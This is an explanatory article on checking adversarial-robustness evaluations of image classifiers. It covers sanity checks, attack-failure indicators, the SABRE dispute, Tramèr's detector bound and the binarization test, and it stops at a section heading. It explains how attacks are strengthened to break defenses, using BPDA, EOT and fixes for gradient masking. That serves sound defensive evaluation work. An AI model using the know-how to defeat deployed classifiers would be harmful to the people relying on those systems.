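Some flaws in an evaluation are easy to agree on because the reported numbers contradict each other or could not occur if the attack worked. Looking for such signs is a passive check that uses only a paper's results or a record of the attack's run, without planting a weakness in the model.

The best-known passive checks come from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, who put an item on their checklist only if it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of.

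### What a working attack should do

An attacker with no limit on the perturbation can turn any image into one of another class, so an unlimited attack should succeed on every image. If it fails on any, the attack is faulty, however good the defense is.

Success should also rise with epsilon. A larger epsilon-ball contains every image in the smaller one, so the attacker gains options and loses none.

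An iterative attack, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, should beat the one-step attack FGSM. The gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current image, and a single large step soon leaves that neighborhood. If the iterative attack does worse than FGSM, it probably has a bug or bad settings, or the gradients are misleading.

White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, because an attacker who knows everything about the model can ignore that knowledge and run the black-box attack. When a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack such as PGD, the likely reason is gradient masking.

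These rules describe the best possible attacker, but real attacks make random choices and stop early, so a violation by a fraction of a percentage point means little. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticizes checklists for producing mostly yes-or-no results and proposes graded measures of gradient masking instead.

A failed check can expose a weak attack while a study is still under way. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems, the researchers set epsilon to 255/255, which allows any image. One iterative attack still left a small network with 16% accuracy instead of zero. They concluded that gradient masking had interfered with the attack, and they worked on a better one instead of treating the network as robust.

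### Why accuracy at a distance of 0.5 must collapse

Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can then set every value to exactly 0.5, because

|x(i) − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 for every x(i) between 0 and 1

Every photograph can therefore become the same uniformly gray picture. If a classifier labels that picture "frog", it is right for the photographs of frogs and wrong for all the others. True robust accuracy at this distance therefore can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are equally large.

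If a paper reports 90% accuracy at this distance, its attack missed an adversarial example that anyone could construct without looking at the model, so the paper has not found a very robust model.

Similar limits apply to other distances. On MNIST, the median straight-line distance between the pixel values of a digit and those of the nearest digit with a different label is less than 9. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can usually replace it with a different digit.

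### Watching the attack while it runs

Final results may show that an attack failed without showing why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, therefore monitor the attack itself. Each of their six indicators detects one kind of failure and comes with a fix:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | Use a smooth substitute (BPDA) |
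| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The attack was still making progress when it stopped | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a simplified stand-in but not the full defense | Attack the full defense |
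| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with unlimited perturbation | Change the loss function |

To measure incomplete optimization, they track the lowest loss the attack has reached so far (their attacks are set up to minimize a loss):

recent progress = improvement in the last 10 steps / improvement over the whole run

The indicator triggers at 1%. If the best loss fell from 5 to 1 over the whole run, and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, recent progress is 0.2/4, or 5%, so the attack should have run longer.

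Pintor and colleagues found a programming error called silent success in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries, CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. The code returned the last image of the run even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

They then repeated the original evaluations of seven defenses on 100 images each and applied the fixes that the indicators called for:

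| Defense | Main problems detected | Accuracy, original attack | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable predictions, incomplete optimization | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimization | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Incomplete optimization | 77% | 1% |
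| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete optimization | 75% | 3% |

The ensemble, for example, had been tested with only ten steps of PGD, and a hundred steps were enough to break it. No indicator triggered for an undefended network, where PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy.

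These are large effects, but six of the seven defenses were already known to fail, and four members of the team had helped develop the seventh, Deep Neural Rejection. Pintor and colleagues also chose the thresholds after looking at measurements from the same models. The experiment therefore shows that the indicators can diagnose familiar problems, but not how many unfamiliar ones they would miss.

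The fixes can also leave an attack much weaker than it could be. k-Winners-Take-All still had 9% accuracy after the fixes, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0.16%. Two indicators were still active, a correct sign that a better attack was possible.

An active indicator doesn't always mean that the reported accuracy is badly wrong. Pintor and colleagues tested six more published models, five of them from RobustBench, and the unlimited attack failed on two to ten of the ten images they tried per model. They called all six evaluations unreliable. But most of these models use some form of adversarial training, and stronger attacks have generally changed the results of such models very little. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still have searched the small epsilon-ball fairly well.

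### SABRE

In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer-security conference, accepted SABRE, a defense that filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its developers, Diallo and Patras, reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the previous best defense. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced SABRE's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code.

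Readers could have seen that something was wrong without running any code. One figure showed SABRE with about 92.66% accuracy at a distance of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image solid gray and leave a classifier nothing to identify. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Both attacks raised accuracy, and PGD, supposedly the stronger one, raised it more. The model made almost four times as many errors without an attack as it did under PGD.

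In their comparison with earlier work, Diallo and Patras also reported about 30% robust accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at a distance of 0.3, although the correct figure is around 90%. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images from the paper, and the model correctly explained the two impossible results. He had told it which figure or paragraph to look at, so this doesn't show that it would have found the problems by itself.

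The cause was a misuse of BPDA, which attackers need only when a defense has no useful gradient. SABRE's filter had one, but the evaluation code discarded it and computed gradients as if the filter did nothing. When Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% with the original seven attack steps and to 0% with a hundred. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras accepted that this attack worked and released a second version that rounded pixel values before filtering them. They told Carlini that they had always intended to include the rounding and had left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. The new code tried to make the rounding differentiable, but its gradient had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so PGD moved away from the adversarial examples. This time the attack needed BPDA, which Carlini applied to the rounding step. The attack success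 rate rose to 100% on a CIFAR-10 model that Carlini had trained because the developers had not supplied one, and to 21% on MNIST. The MNIST result is worse for the defense than the 13% that a 2017 paper had reported for rounding alone.

The third version, from late May 2024, came with a trained CIFAR-10 model and about 300 lines of changes. It rounded values to eight levels inside the filter, which made the gradient exactly zero. PGD could not improve its attack without a gradient, so the model appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini turned off the rounding while computing the attack, turned it back on for the final test, and measured 0% accuracy.

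A fourth version, released on June 4, removed all the rounding. Running the standard PGD test on it raised accuracy to 100%. The paper had reported 93%, so Carlini concluded that this code could not have produced the published results. Since following the gradient made the model more accurate, he put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The developers had earlier called the rounding a necessary part of SABRE, but now said the version without it matched their original experiments.

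Carlini printed the SABRE team's full reply to his criticism. They objected to judging research with a language model, which can make factual errors. They attributed the rising accuracy to SABRE filtering more strongly when it detects more noise. They agreed that the argument about a distance of 0.5 was sound in theory, but said that this "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". That is true, and because an attack can miss perturbations that exist, their figure is weak evidence of robustness.

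They said they had used BPDA to ensure differentiability regardless of implementation details. The low figure for adversarial training came from training with 7 steps of PGD instead of 40. They also argued that an attack with many steps need not beat one with a single step, because standard attacks keep changing an image after it has fooled the model. This can happen, but it is the silent-success error that Pintor and colleagues describe, and the solution is to repair the attack.

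The main disagreement was about adaptive attacks. Diallo and Patras took "adaptive" to mean choosing the most successful of several existing attacks for each input, and left attacks designed against SABRE for future work. They also excluded gradient-free attacks from their threat model. Carlini replied that the usual meaning of "adaptive" is well established, and that any attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them.

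Most of this history comes from Carlini's account, but the central facts are in the code. The case also shows the limits of a checklist. This one had been public for five years, but the reviewers either didn't apply it or didn't act on what they found.

### A check from theory

A different kind of check is to ask whether a result would imply something much harder to believe. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) applied this check to detectors, which can reject a suspicious image instead of classifying it. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier than classification.

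A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
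2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose z lies within ε/2 of the original image x. The search in the second step can't come up empty, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Whatever image the search finds is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so the distance from x is at most

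ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within that distance, the detector gives the right label to every image it accepts. The classifier's answer is therefore correct.

Searching every image in the ball is far too slow to be practical, but the construction needs no additional training data, and a shortage of data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. If researchers don't know how to get better classifiers by using more computing power on the same data, a detector that could be converted into such a classifier would be a major breakthrough.

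Tramèr compared 14 published detectors with the best classifiers known at half the distance. Twelve implied a classifier better than any known. Some examples follow, with distances either straight-line or, where written as a fraction of 255, the largest change to any pixel value:

| Detector | Data | Distance | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
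| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26/255 | At least 7% | 5% |
| The Odds Are Odd | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

Where a paper didn't report accuracy with detection, Tramèr computed a cautious minimum by subtracting all the error rates from 100%. For example, Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector had a 5% classification error, missed up to 19% of attacks and wrongly rejected up to 20% of normal images. Its accuracy was therefore at least 56%, while the best classifier had 10% accuracy against attacks at half the distance. Their MNIST claim is even stranger, because it covers attacks at a distance of 8.9, which is greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another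 class.

Tramèr says the claimed results of all twelve detectors imply robustness far beyond the state of the art. This is true of most of them, but a few gaps are small, such as 7% against 5%. The check means a reader should be as skeptical of a detector as of the breakthrough it implies. It doesn't refute the claim, since nobody has proved that extra computation can't produce better classifiers.

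Certified defenses, whose accuracy figures are proven, fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The two detectors that passed were The Odds Are Odd and one by Jha and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the detection rate of The Odds Are Odd to zero in 2020, so its claim was wrong even though it was plausible by this standard.

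### When an evaluation passes

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defenses to pass every check, and note that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, doesn't pass them all.

Researchers have nevertheless used such lists as evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues had named five signs of obfuscated gradients and warned that these might not cover every case. The signs largely overlap with the checks above, but include one more: random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack missed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that took the absence of all five signs as evidence of real robustness.

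Popovic and colleagues' counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained it on 100 classes of ImageNet and attacked it at 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, accuracy was 60.6% with the noise and 50.9% without it, an apparent gain of almost 10 points. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws (EOT), accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. They relied on the developers' report about the five signs and didn't repeat the checks on their own models, but PGD with EOT removed the gain in every version they trained. They suggest adding EOT to the list, but say it would still miss some cases.

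*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) proposes a malware detector that rounds its input more coarsely when it is uncertain. The detector measures uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network. Rounding and randomness are both well-known causes of gradient masking, so Chaudhary and Doppalpudi tested for it with two black-box attacks. These succeeded 24.3% and 18.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% to 37.2% for the gradient-based attacks. They concluded that the pattern "indicates genuine robustness rather than gradient masking".

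The black-box attacks may have been too weak. They were limited to 5,000 and 3,000 queries, while Carlini and colleagues consider more than 100,000 normal for this kind of attack. The 2019 guidelines also note that gradient-free attacks are most likely to fail on randomized models. One would therefore expect a low black-box success rate on this detector with or without gradient masking.

Another of the paper's results violates the same guidelines. An adaptive attack should do better than any other, but the one that combined BPDA and EOT, which was limited to 50 queries, succeeded only 31.5% of the time, compared with 35.2% for ordinary PGD and 37.2% for C&W, an older optimization attack. The attacks may have had different perturbation limits, which would make the comparison less clear. But Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also attribute their results against C&W to "gradient disruption" caused by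 the rounding, which is close to a definition of gradient masking.

A cleaner example is A3, an image defense by Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. A3 is a small module that rescales the signals inside an adversarially trained network. Gonçalves and colleagues wanted to avoid gradient masking and designed the module to be differentiable. They also tested what happens when someone switches it off after training:

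| Attack (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Ordinary adversarial training | Trained with A3, module off | Trained with A3, module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 56.96% | 57.78% | 62.43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 51.56% | 58.66% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 48.87% | 57.01% |
| C&W | 48.19% | 51.62% | 52.33% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 46.72% | 47.28% |

In every column, PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM and gets stronger with more steps, as the checks require. But switching the module on raises accuracy by 8.1 points under 100-step PGD and by only 0.6 points under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent benefit during use is probably resistance to PGD in particular. Training with A3 may still have helped, since even with the module off, the network is 2.4 points more accurate than the ordinary one under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues reported all these numbers, so a careful reader can see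 the difference, but someone who only checked whether more steps made PGD stronger would have found nothing wrong.

A large violation of one of these checks is strong evidence that an attack isn't working properly, and finding one often takes no extra work. Passing is much weaker evidence that the attack works, because a weak attack can improve with more steps and a larger epsilon and still miss most adversarial examples. To measure how much an attack misses, researchers have to run it where the right answer is known. The 2019 guidelines already recommend that researchers first try newly invented attacks on models they have deliberately made vulnerable.

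## How the binarization test works

The binarization test, proposed by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2022, plants an adversarial example close to each test image and then runs a paper's own attack to see whether the attack finds one. The idea follows from their comparison of a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof.

### Defenses as theorems

Suppose someone circulates a proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture in computer science that, roughly, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. A critic can refute the proof by finding a wrong step. This is far easier than showing that the conjecture is false, which would take a fast algorithm for a problem thought to have none. Mathematicians accept the objection "there is a flaw in your proof on line 9" even from someone who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true.

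Researchers who doubt a defense normally have to produce altered images that fool the model. For the k-Winners-Take-All defense, this took an attack with 20,000 random perturbations at every step. Zimmermann and colleagues think it should be enough to show that the evaluation is flawed, just as one can reject a proof that P ≠ NP by finding an error in it, without proving that P = NP. A defense paper claims that no attacker within the threat model can succeed, and the evaluation is its evidence for that claim. If the evaluation is flawed, readers have no reason to believe the claim, although it may still be true.

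The analogy with a proof is weaker when no errors are found, because a proof without errors establishes its theorem, while an evaluation without visible errors shows only that certain attacks failed. Failing the binarization test is therefore stronger evidence against an evaluation than passing is in its favor.

### A unit test for attacks

Programmers check individual pieces of code with unit tests, which run the code on inputs with known correct outputs. For example, a sorting function should turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. If it doesn't, nobody should trust its results on a list of a million numbers.

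An active test is a positive control for an attack. Researchers build a model that certainly has an adversarial example inside the epsilon-ball, run the attack on it exactly as in the original evaluation, and check whether the attack finds one. Similarly, a laboratory can check its detection method by adding a substance to a blood sample. If the method fails to detect the substance, the laboratory knows that the method doesn't work.

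The passive check with an unlimited perturbation also relies on a known answer, but an attack that passes it may still search a small epsilon-ball badly. The binarization test plants its adversarial example inside the epsilon-ball that the paper's claim covers.

The vulnerable model also has to resemble the defense. Ordinary PGD easily fools an undefended network, but that doesn't show that it works against a defense that masks gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore make the vulnerable model by changing as little of the defense as possible.

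The test only checks whether the attack found an adversarial example, so it works for any kind of attack. Most of Pintor and colleagues' indicators, by comparison, monitor the progress of a gradient-based attack. An earlier defense also planted adversarial examples, using them as "honeypots" to lure and detect attackers, but a later attack got around it.

### Building the vulnerable model

A standard image classifier consists of a feature extractor and a linear readout. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns an image x into a list of numbers f\*(x), called the image's features. The readout is the last layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. The test keeps the feature extractor and replaces the readout. Most defenses act on the image or inside the network, so anything in the original model that misled the attack is normally still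 in the modified one.

The test builds a separate two-class model for each test image, which is where its name comes from. If x₀ is the original image, the steps are:

1. Draw random images near x₀. Inner points lie well inside the epsilon-ball, and boundary points lie on its edge:

   inner points: distance from x₀ < ξ · ε

   boundary points: distance from x₀ = ε

   The number ξ (xi) is slightly below 1, which leaves a gap between the two groups. The original image counts as an inner point.

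2. Run all these images through the feature extractor.

3. Train a new readout with weights w and bias b to label the inner points 0 and the boundary points 1:

   h(x) = 1 if w · f\*(x) + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

4. Check that the readout labels every one of these points correctly. If it can't, skip the image.

5. Adjust b to move the dividing line toward the boundary points. With a single boundary point, the line goes where w · f\*(x) equals

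   s(inner) + κ · [s(boundary) − s(inner)]

Here s(inner) is the value of w · f\*(x) at the inner point closest to the line, s(boundary) is its value at the boundary point, and κ (kappa) is a fraction between 0 and 1.

6. Multiply w and b by a constant so that the new scores cover about the same range as those of the original classifier.

The new model labels the original image 0 and the boundary point 1, and the two are exactly ε apart. The boundary point is therefore an adversarial example that is known without a search.

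The labels no longer mean anything to a person. If the original is a photograph of a frog, both classes contain slightly noisy versions of the same frog. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe the new outputs as arbitrary and without inherent meaning. This doesn't harm the test, because the attacker only tries to change the model's answer, whatever that answer stands for.

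The fourth step rarely fails. A flat surface can separate one point from a group unless that point is a weighted average of points in the group, which is unlikely for randomly drawn images with hundreds of features each. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip only a few images, all for a single defense, and they attribute this to the defense's random component. Randomness also weakens the guarantee somewhat. If an image's features change each time it passes through the network, the new model may not always label the planted point 1.

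The rescaling in the last step doesn't change any of the model's decisions. It is there because some weak attacks fail when scores are very large or very small, as AutoAttack's developers found with cross-entropy loss. Without rescaling, an attack could pass or fail the test for a reason that doesn't apply to the original defense.

The attack may also need a small change to work with two classes instead of ten. For example, AutoAttack's second loss function divides by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, and a two-class model has only two scores.

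Zimmermann and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Usual value | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 512, chosen at random from the CIFAR-10 test set | None |
| Largest change to a pixel value (ε) | 8/255 | 0.01 for one defense |
| Inner points per image, besides the original | 999 | 9,999 for one defense |
| Boundary points per image | 1 | 10 for one defense |
| Reach of the inner points (ξ) | 0.95 | None |
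| Position of the dividing line (κ) | 0.999 | None |
| Pass mark | 0.95 | None |

The value of ξ follows from the paper's description of the gap as 5% of ε. The paper's appendix swaps ξ with η (eta), which belongs to the version of the test for detectors.

The boundary point was a corner of the epsilon-ball, where each of the image's 3,072 numbers has changed by the full 8 steps, up or down. There are about 10^925 such corners. Choosing one makes the test harder than choosing an arbitrary point on the boundary.

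The study took about 2,500 hours on single RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards for thirteen defenses, or roughly 190 hours per defense. Much of the work is repetitive because each of the 512 images needs its own readout and attack.

### The test score and the random attack

The tester now runs the original attack on each new model, with the original code and settings. The attack succeeds on an image if it finds any point in the epsilon-ball that the model labels 1, even if that isn't the planted point.

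test score = images on which the attack succeeds / images tested

With 512 images, an attack has to succeed on at least 487 to reach the pass mark of 0.95.

A high score is impressive only if the planted weakness was hard to find. The tester therefore also tries random points in the epsilon-ball and measures how often at least one gets the label 1, called the random attack success rate (R-ASR). As a general rule, Zimmermann and colleagues suggest trying about as many random points as the attack makes queries, so an attack with 100 PGD steps would be compared with 100 random points.

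The experiments used 400 random points per image, 200 from throughout the ball and 200 from its corners. Adding the corners raised the R-ASR considerably, presumably because the planted point is also a corner and random corners resemble it more than other points do. Including them makes the R-ASR a more realistic measure of how easy the test is.

A score of 0.98 shows that an attack is much better than random guessing if guessing scores 0.02, but it shows very little if guessing scores 0.97.

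### An example with one pixel

Suppose an image has a single pixel whose value can be any number. The original value is 0 and ε is 1, so the attacker may choose any value from −1 to 1. The model's only feature is the pixel value.

The tester plants an adversarial example at 1. The nearest inner point is at 0.95, and with κ at 0.999, the dividing line is at

0.95 + 0.999 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.99995

The model therefore labels values above 0.99995 as 1 and all others as 0. Its score is x − 0.99995, which grows steadily with x.

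PGD starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1. The correct label is 0, so the loss grows with the score, and the gradient points upward everywhere. The attack moves to 0.1, then 0.2, and reaches 1 after ten steps. If it takes an eleventh step, the projection brings it back to 1. The attack has found the planted example, so it passes the test.

Suppose a bug makes the attack's code return a gradient of zero. Every step has length zero, so the attack is still at its starting point, 0, after a thousand steps and fails. On the original defense, the same bug would have produced high robust accuracy. In the test, an adversarial example certainly exists, so the failure must come from the attack.

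The test also reveals more ordinary mistakes. With only five steps of 0.1, PGD stops at 0.5. If the gradient has the wrong sign, as in one version of SABRE, the attack moves to −1 and stays there.

Random guessing rarely works in this example. A number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 lies above 0.99995 with probability

0.00005 / 2 = 0.000025

The chance that at least one of 400 such draws succeeds is

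1 − (1 − 0.000025)^400 ≈ 0.01

The working attack always succeeds, while 400 random guesses succeed about 1% of the time. Drawing the guesses from the corners would not work in this example, because a single pixel has only two corners, −1 and 1, and one of them is the planted point. With real images, a random guess is unlikely to pick the right one of 10^925 corners.

### Too easy or too hard

The test's difficulty depends mainly on how much of the epsilon-ball is labeled 1. Adding inner points makes the test harder, because the readout must label them all 0, while adding boundary points makes it easier by planting more adversarial examples. Moving the dividing line closer to the planted point also makes the test harder, because fewer points lie on the far side.

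In the one-pixel example, the position of the line has a large effect on random guessing:

| κ | Dividing line | Success of one random draw | Success of 400 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 1.25% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.25% | 63% |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.025% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 0.99995 | 0.0025% | 1% |

When κ is 0.5, the test is too easy, because an attack with the zero-gradient bug would nearly always pass if it restarted from 400 random points and checked each one.

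But a very hard test can fail an attack that is good enough for the original defense. Suppose an attack works properly but never goes beyond 0.999 of epsilon, because its code leaves a small margin to keep rounding errors from pushing the image out of the epsilon-ball. It fails with κ at 0.999 or 0.99 and passes at 0.9. If the original defense has adversarial examples everywhere above 0.6, the attack would find them easily, so failing the harder tests would be misleading.

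Zimmermann and colleagues write in their abstract that any correct attack must succeed on the modified network. This is strictly true only of an attack that never misses an existing adversarial example, which no practical attack can guarantee. They later acknowledge that the planted example may be harder to find than those in the original defense, in which case a strong attack can fail.

To set the difficulty, the tester starts with the hardest test and makes it easier until the attack finds nearly all the planted examples. An earlier workshop version of the paper, by Zimmermann and colleagues, adds that the hardest test must still be computationally feasible. If the attack never gets a near-perfect score, it has failed. Otherwise, the tester compares its score with the R-ASR at the same settings.

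The researchers start with the hardest version because they consider passing a weak attack worse than failing a strong one. A developer whose attack fails can investigate and perhaps improve it, while a weak attack that passes gives false confidence.

Making the test easier until the attack passes would be cheating if the R-ASR weren't also measured. For example, the buggy attack with 400 random restarts passes once κ is down to 0.5, but random guessing then succeeds just as often. The test score has to be substantially higher than the R-ASR, although Zimmermann and colleagues don't say by how much. If a paper reports only the test score, readers can't tell whether the attack did better than random guessing.

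Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the effect of κ with a 2019 defense by Mustafa and colleagues. The defense had 32.32% robust accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB (the last two are both part of AutoAttack). As κ increased, the R-ASR and the test scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell, but FAB still found every planted example. For this defense, the test could therefore be made hard enough to fail the two weaker attacks while still passing FAB.

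The FAB attack found no adversarial examples when Croce and Hein ran it on the k-Winners-Take-All defense. An attack that passes the test for one defense may fail against another, so each new defense needs its own test.

### Two tests for detectors

When a defense includes a detector, an attack must make the classifier give a wrong answer and get the altered image past the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test for such defenses, and an attack must pass both.

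In the regular test, the detector must accept the planted point, so the tester draws random boundary points until the detector accepts one. The tester leaves the detector unchanged because adapting it to the new model could itself be a difficult optimization problem.

Some attacks on detectors, such as the one that defeated The Odds Are Odd, also need an ordinary image of another class to imitate. The two-class model has no such images, because both classes consist of variations on a single photograph. The tester therefore adds reference points outside the epsilon-ball:

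reference points: distance from x₀ = η · ε, with η = 1.75

When the bound is the usual 8/255, these images are 14/255 from the original, which is too far to count as adversarial examples. The detector must accept them, and the readout learns to label them 1, like the planted point. The attack can still use them as references for its own images.

An attack that ignores the detector could pass the regular test even though it would fail against the real defense. The developers tuned the detector for the original ten-class problem, so it may reject very few of the images that come up in the new one. Many published evaluations of detectors have used attacks that ignore the detector.

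The inverted test is meant to close the loophole. The tester reverses the detector's answers and repeats the same procedure, so the planted point is now one the detector rejects, and the attack has to find an image that gets the label 1 and that the detector also rejects. Such an image should exist, because a detector that never rejects an adversarial example offers no protection.

Suppose an attack ignores the detector and always finds an image with the label 1, and the detector rejects 10% of these images. The attack scores about 0.9 in the regular test and about 0.1 in the inverted one. If the detector rejected 90% of them, the scores would be reversed. An attack that takes the detector into account can do well on both tests, because it searches for accepted images in one and rejected images in the other. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore use the lower score as the result. They set each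 detector to raise false alarms on 5% of normal images.

According to Zimmermann and colleagues, passing both tests indicates that an attack properly takes the detector into account. This seems likely but not certain, because an attack that ignored the detector could still pass both if it happened to land very close to the planted point each time. The detector would probably treat the two images alike.

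### Defenses with a different last layer

The procedure assumes that the last layer is a linear readout. If a defense uses something else, the tester has to build a two-class version of that mechanism, because replacing it with a linear layer might remove the part that makes the attack fail.

This was fairly simple for two of the thirteen defenses. One combines the outputs of several readouts, so Zimmermann and colleagues replaced these with a newly trained group of two-class readouts. The other assigns each class a fixed point in feature space, called a prototype, and chooses the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's features. For this defense, they kept two prototypes, one for the inner points and one for the boundary points, and retrained the layer that maps features to prototypes.

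A nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by comparing it with stored examples, would also need an adapted test. Zimmermann and colleagues think a suitable version may be difficult or impossible to build for classifiers that use generative models to estimate how likely an image is under each class.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the test for "Ensemble everything everywhere", reducing the model to two classes and always attacking from class 0 to class 1. They note that the bias should be set so that random search doesn't easily find adversarial examples.

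On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues advise developers to design active tests that fit the claims they make for a defense. This is sensible because developers know their own defense best, but it also lets them choose how hard the test of their own evaluation is. Readers would need to see the test's design and the R-ASR, along with the score, to judge whether the test was hard to pass.

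## How well the binarization test detects weak evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues tried the binarization test on thirteen published defenses, and eleven of the original attacks scored below the pass mark of 0.95. Nine of those eleven came from papers whose defenses other researchers had already broken, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two themselves. Both defenses whose original attacks passed also had known breaks. There was therefore a better attack to compare with the original one in every case:

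| Original attack | Better attack | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Passed | Seven: thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All, The Odds Are Odd, and those of Sarkar, Yang, Verma and Swami, and Pang (a new training loss) |
| Failed | Failed | Four: those of Mustafa, Shan, Zhang and Xu, and Pang (mixing the input with other images) |
| Passed | Passed | Two: those of Sen, and Zhang and Wang |

The better attacks lowered every defense's robust accuracy by at least 12%, so all thirteen papers had overstated their defense's robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues write in their abstract that the original evaluations of eleven defenses fail the test, "while stronger attacks that break these defenses pass it". The table shows this is true of seven of the eleven.

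### Two new breaks

Sarkar and colleagues' 2021 defense had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack in its original evaluation scored 0.04 in the binarization test, meaning it found an adversarial example for only about 20 of the 512 images, although every image had one.

Zimmermann and colleagues then read the evaluation code and found a mistake in how it handled batch normalization, a common type of layer that shifts and rescales the signals inside a network. During training, the layer uses the average and spread of the current batch of images. After training, it should use fixed, stored values instead, so that the model treats an image the same way whatever else is in the batch. The original code did not keep these values fixed, so the model's behavior changed while the attack was running. The binarization test replaces only the last layer, so the same mistake affected the attack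 on the modified model.

Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack now scored 1.0 in the test and reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 1% or less. They report the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Yang and colleagues' defense, a detector that looks for traces of tampering in the classifier's inner layers, had a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The original attack targeted only the classifier, not the detector. It scored 0.26 in the regular test, where the altered image has to get past the detector, and 0.63 in the inverted test, where the detector has to reject it.

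These two scores add up to 0.89, which is about what one would expect from an attack that fools the two-class model on roughly nine images in ten and leaves it to chance whether the detector flags them. The sum is only a rough guide because the two tests use different planted points.

The replacement attack, also based on PGD, aimed both to change the classifier's answer and to avoid detection by making the image's features match those of an ordinary image as closely as possible. It scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

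Sarkar's and Yang's defenses are better evidence for the test than the other eleven, because their evaluations failed it before anyone had broken the defenses. With the older defenses, the team already knew which evaluations should fail, since Carlini and Tramèr, who helped develop the test, had also helped break several of them. But these two correct predictions out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%.

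### Two flawed evaluations that passed

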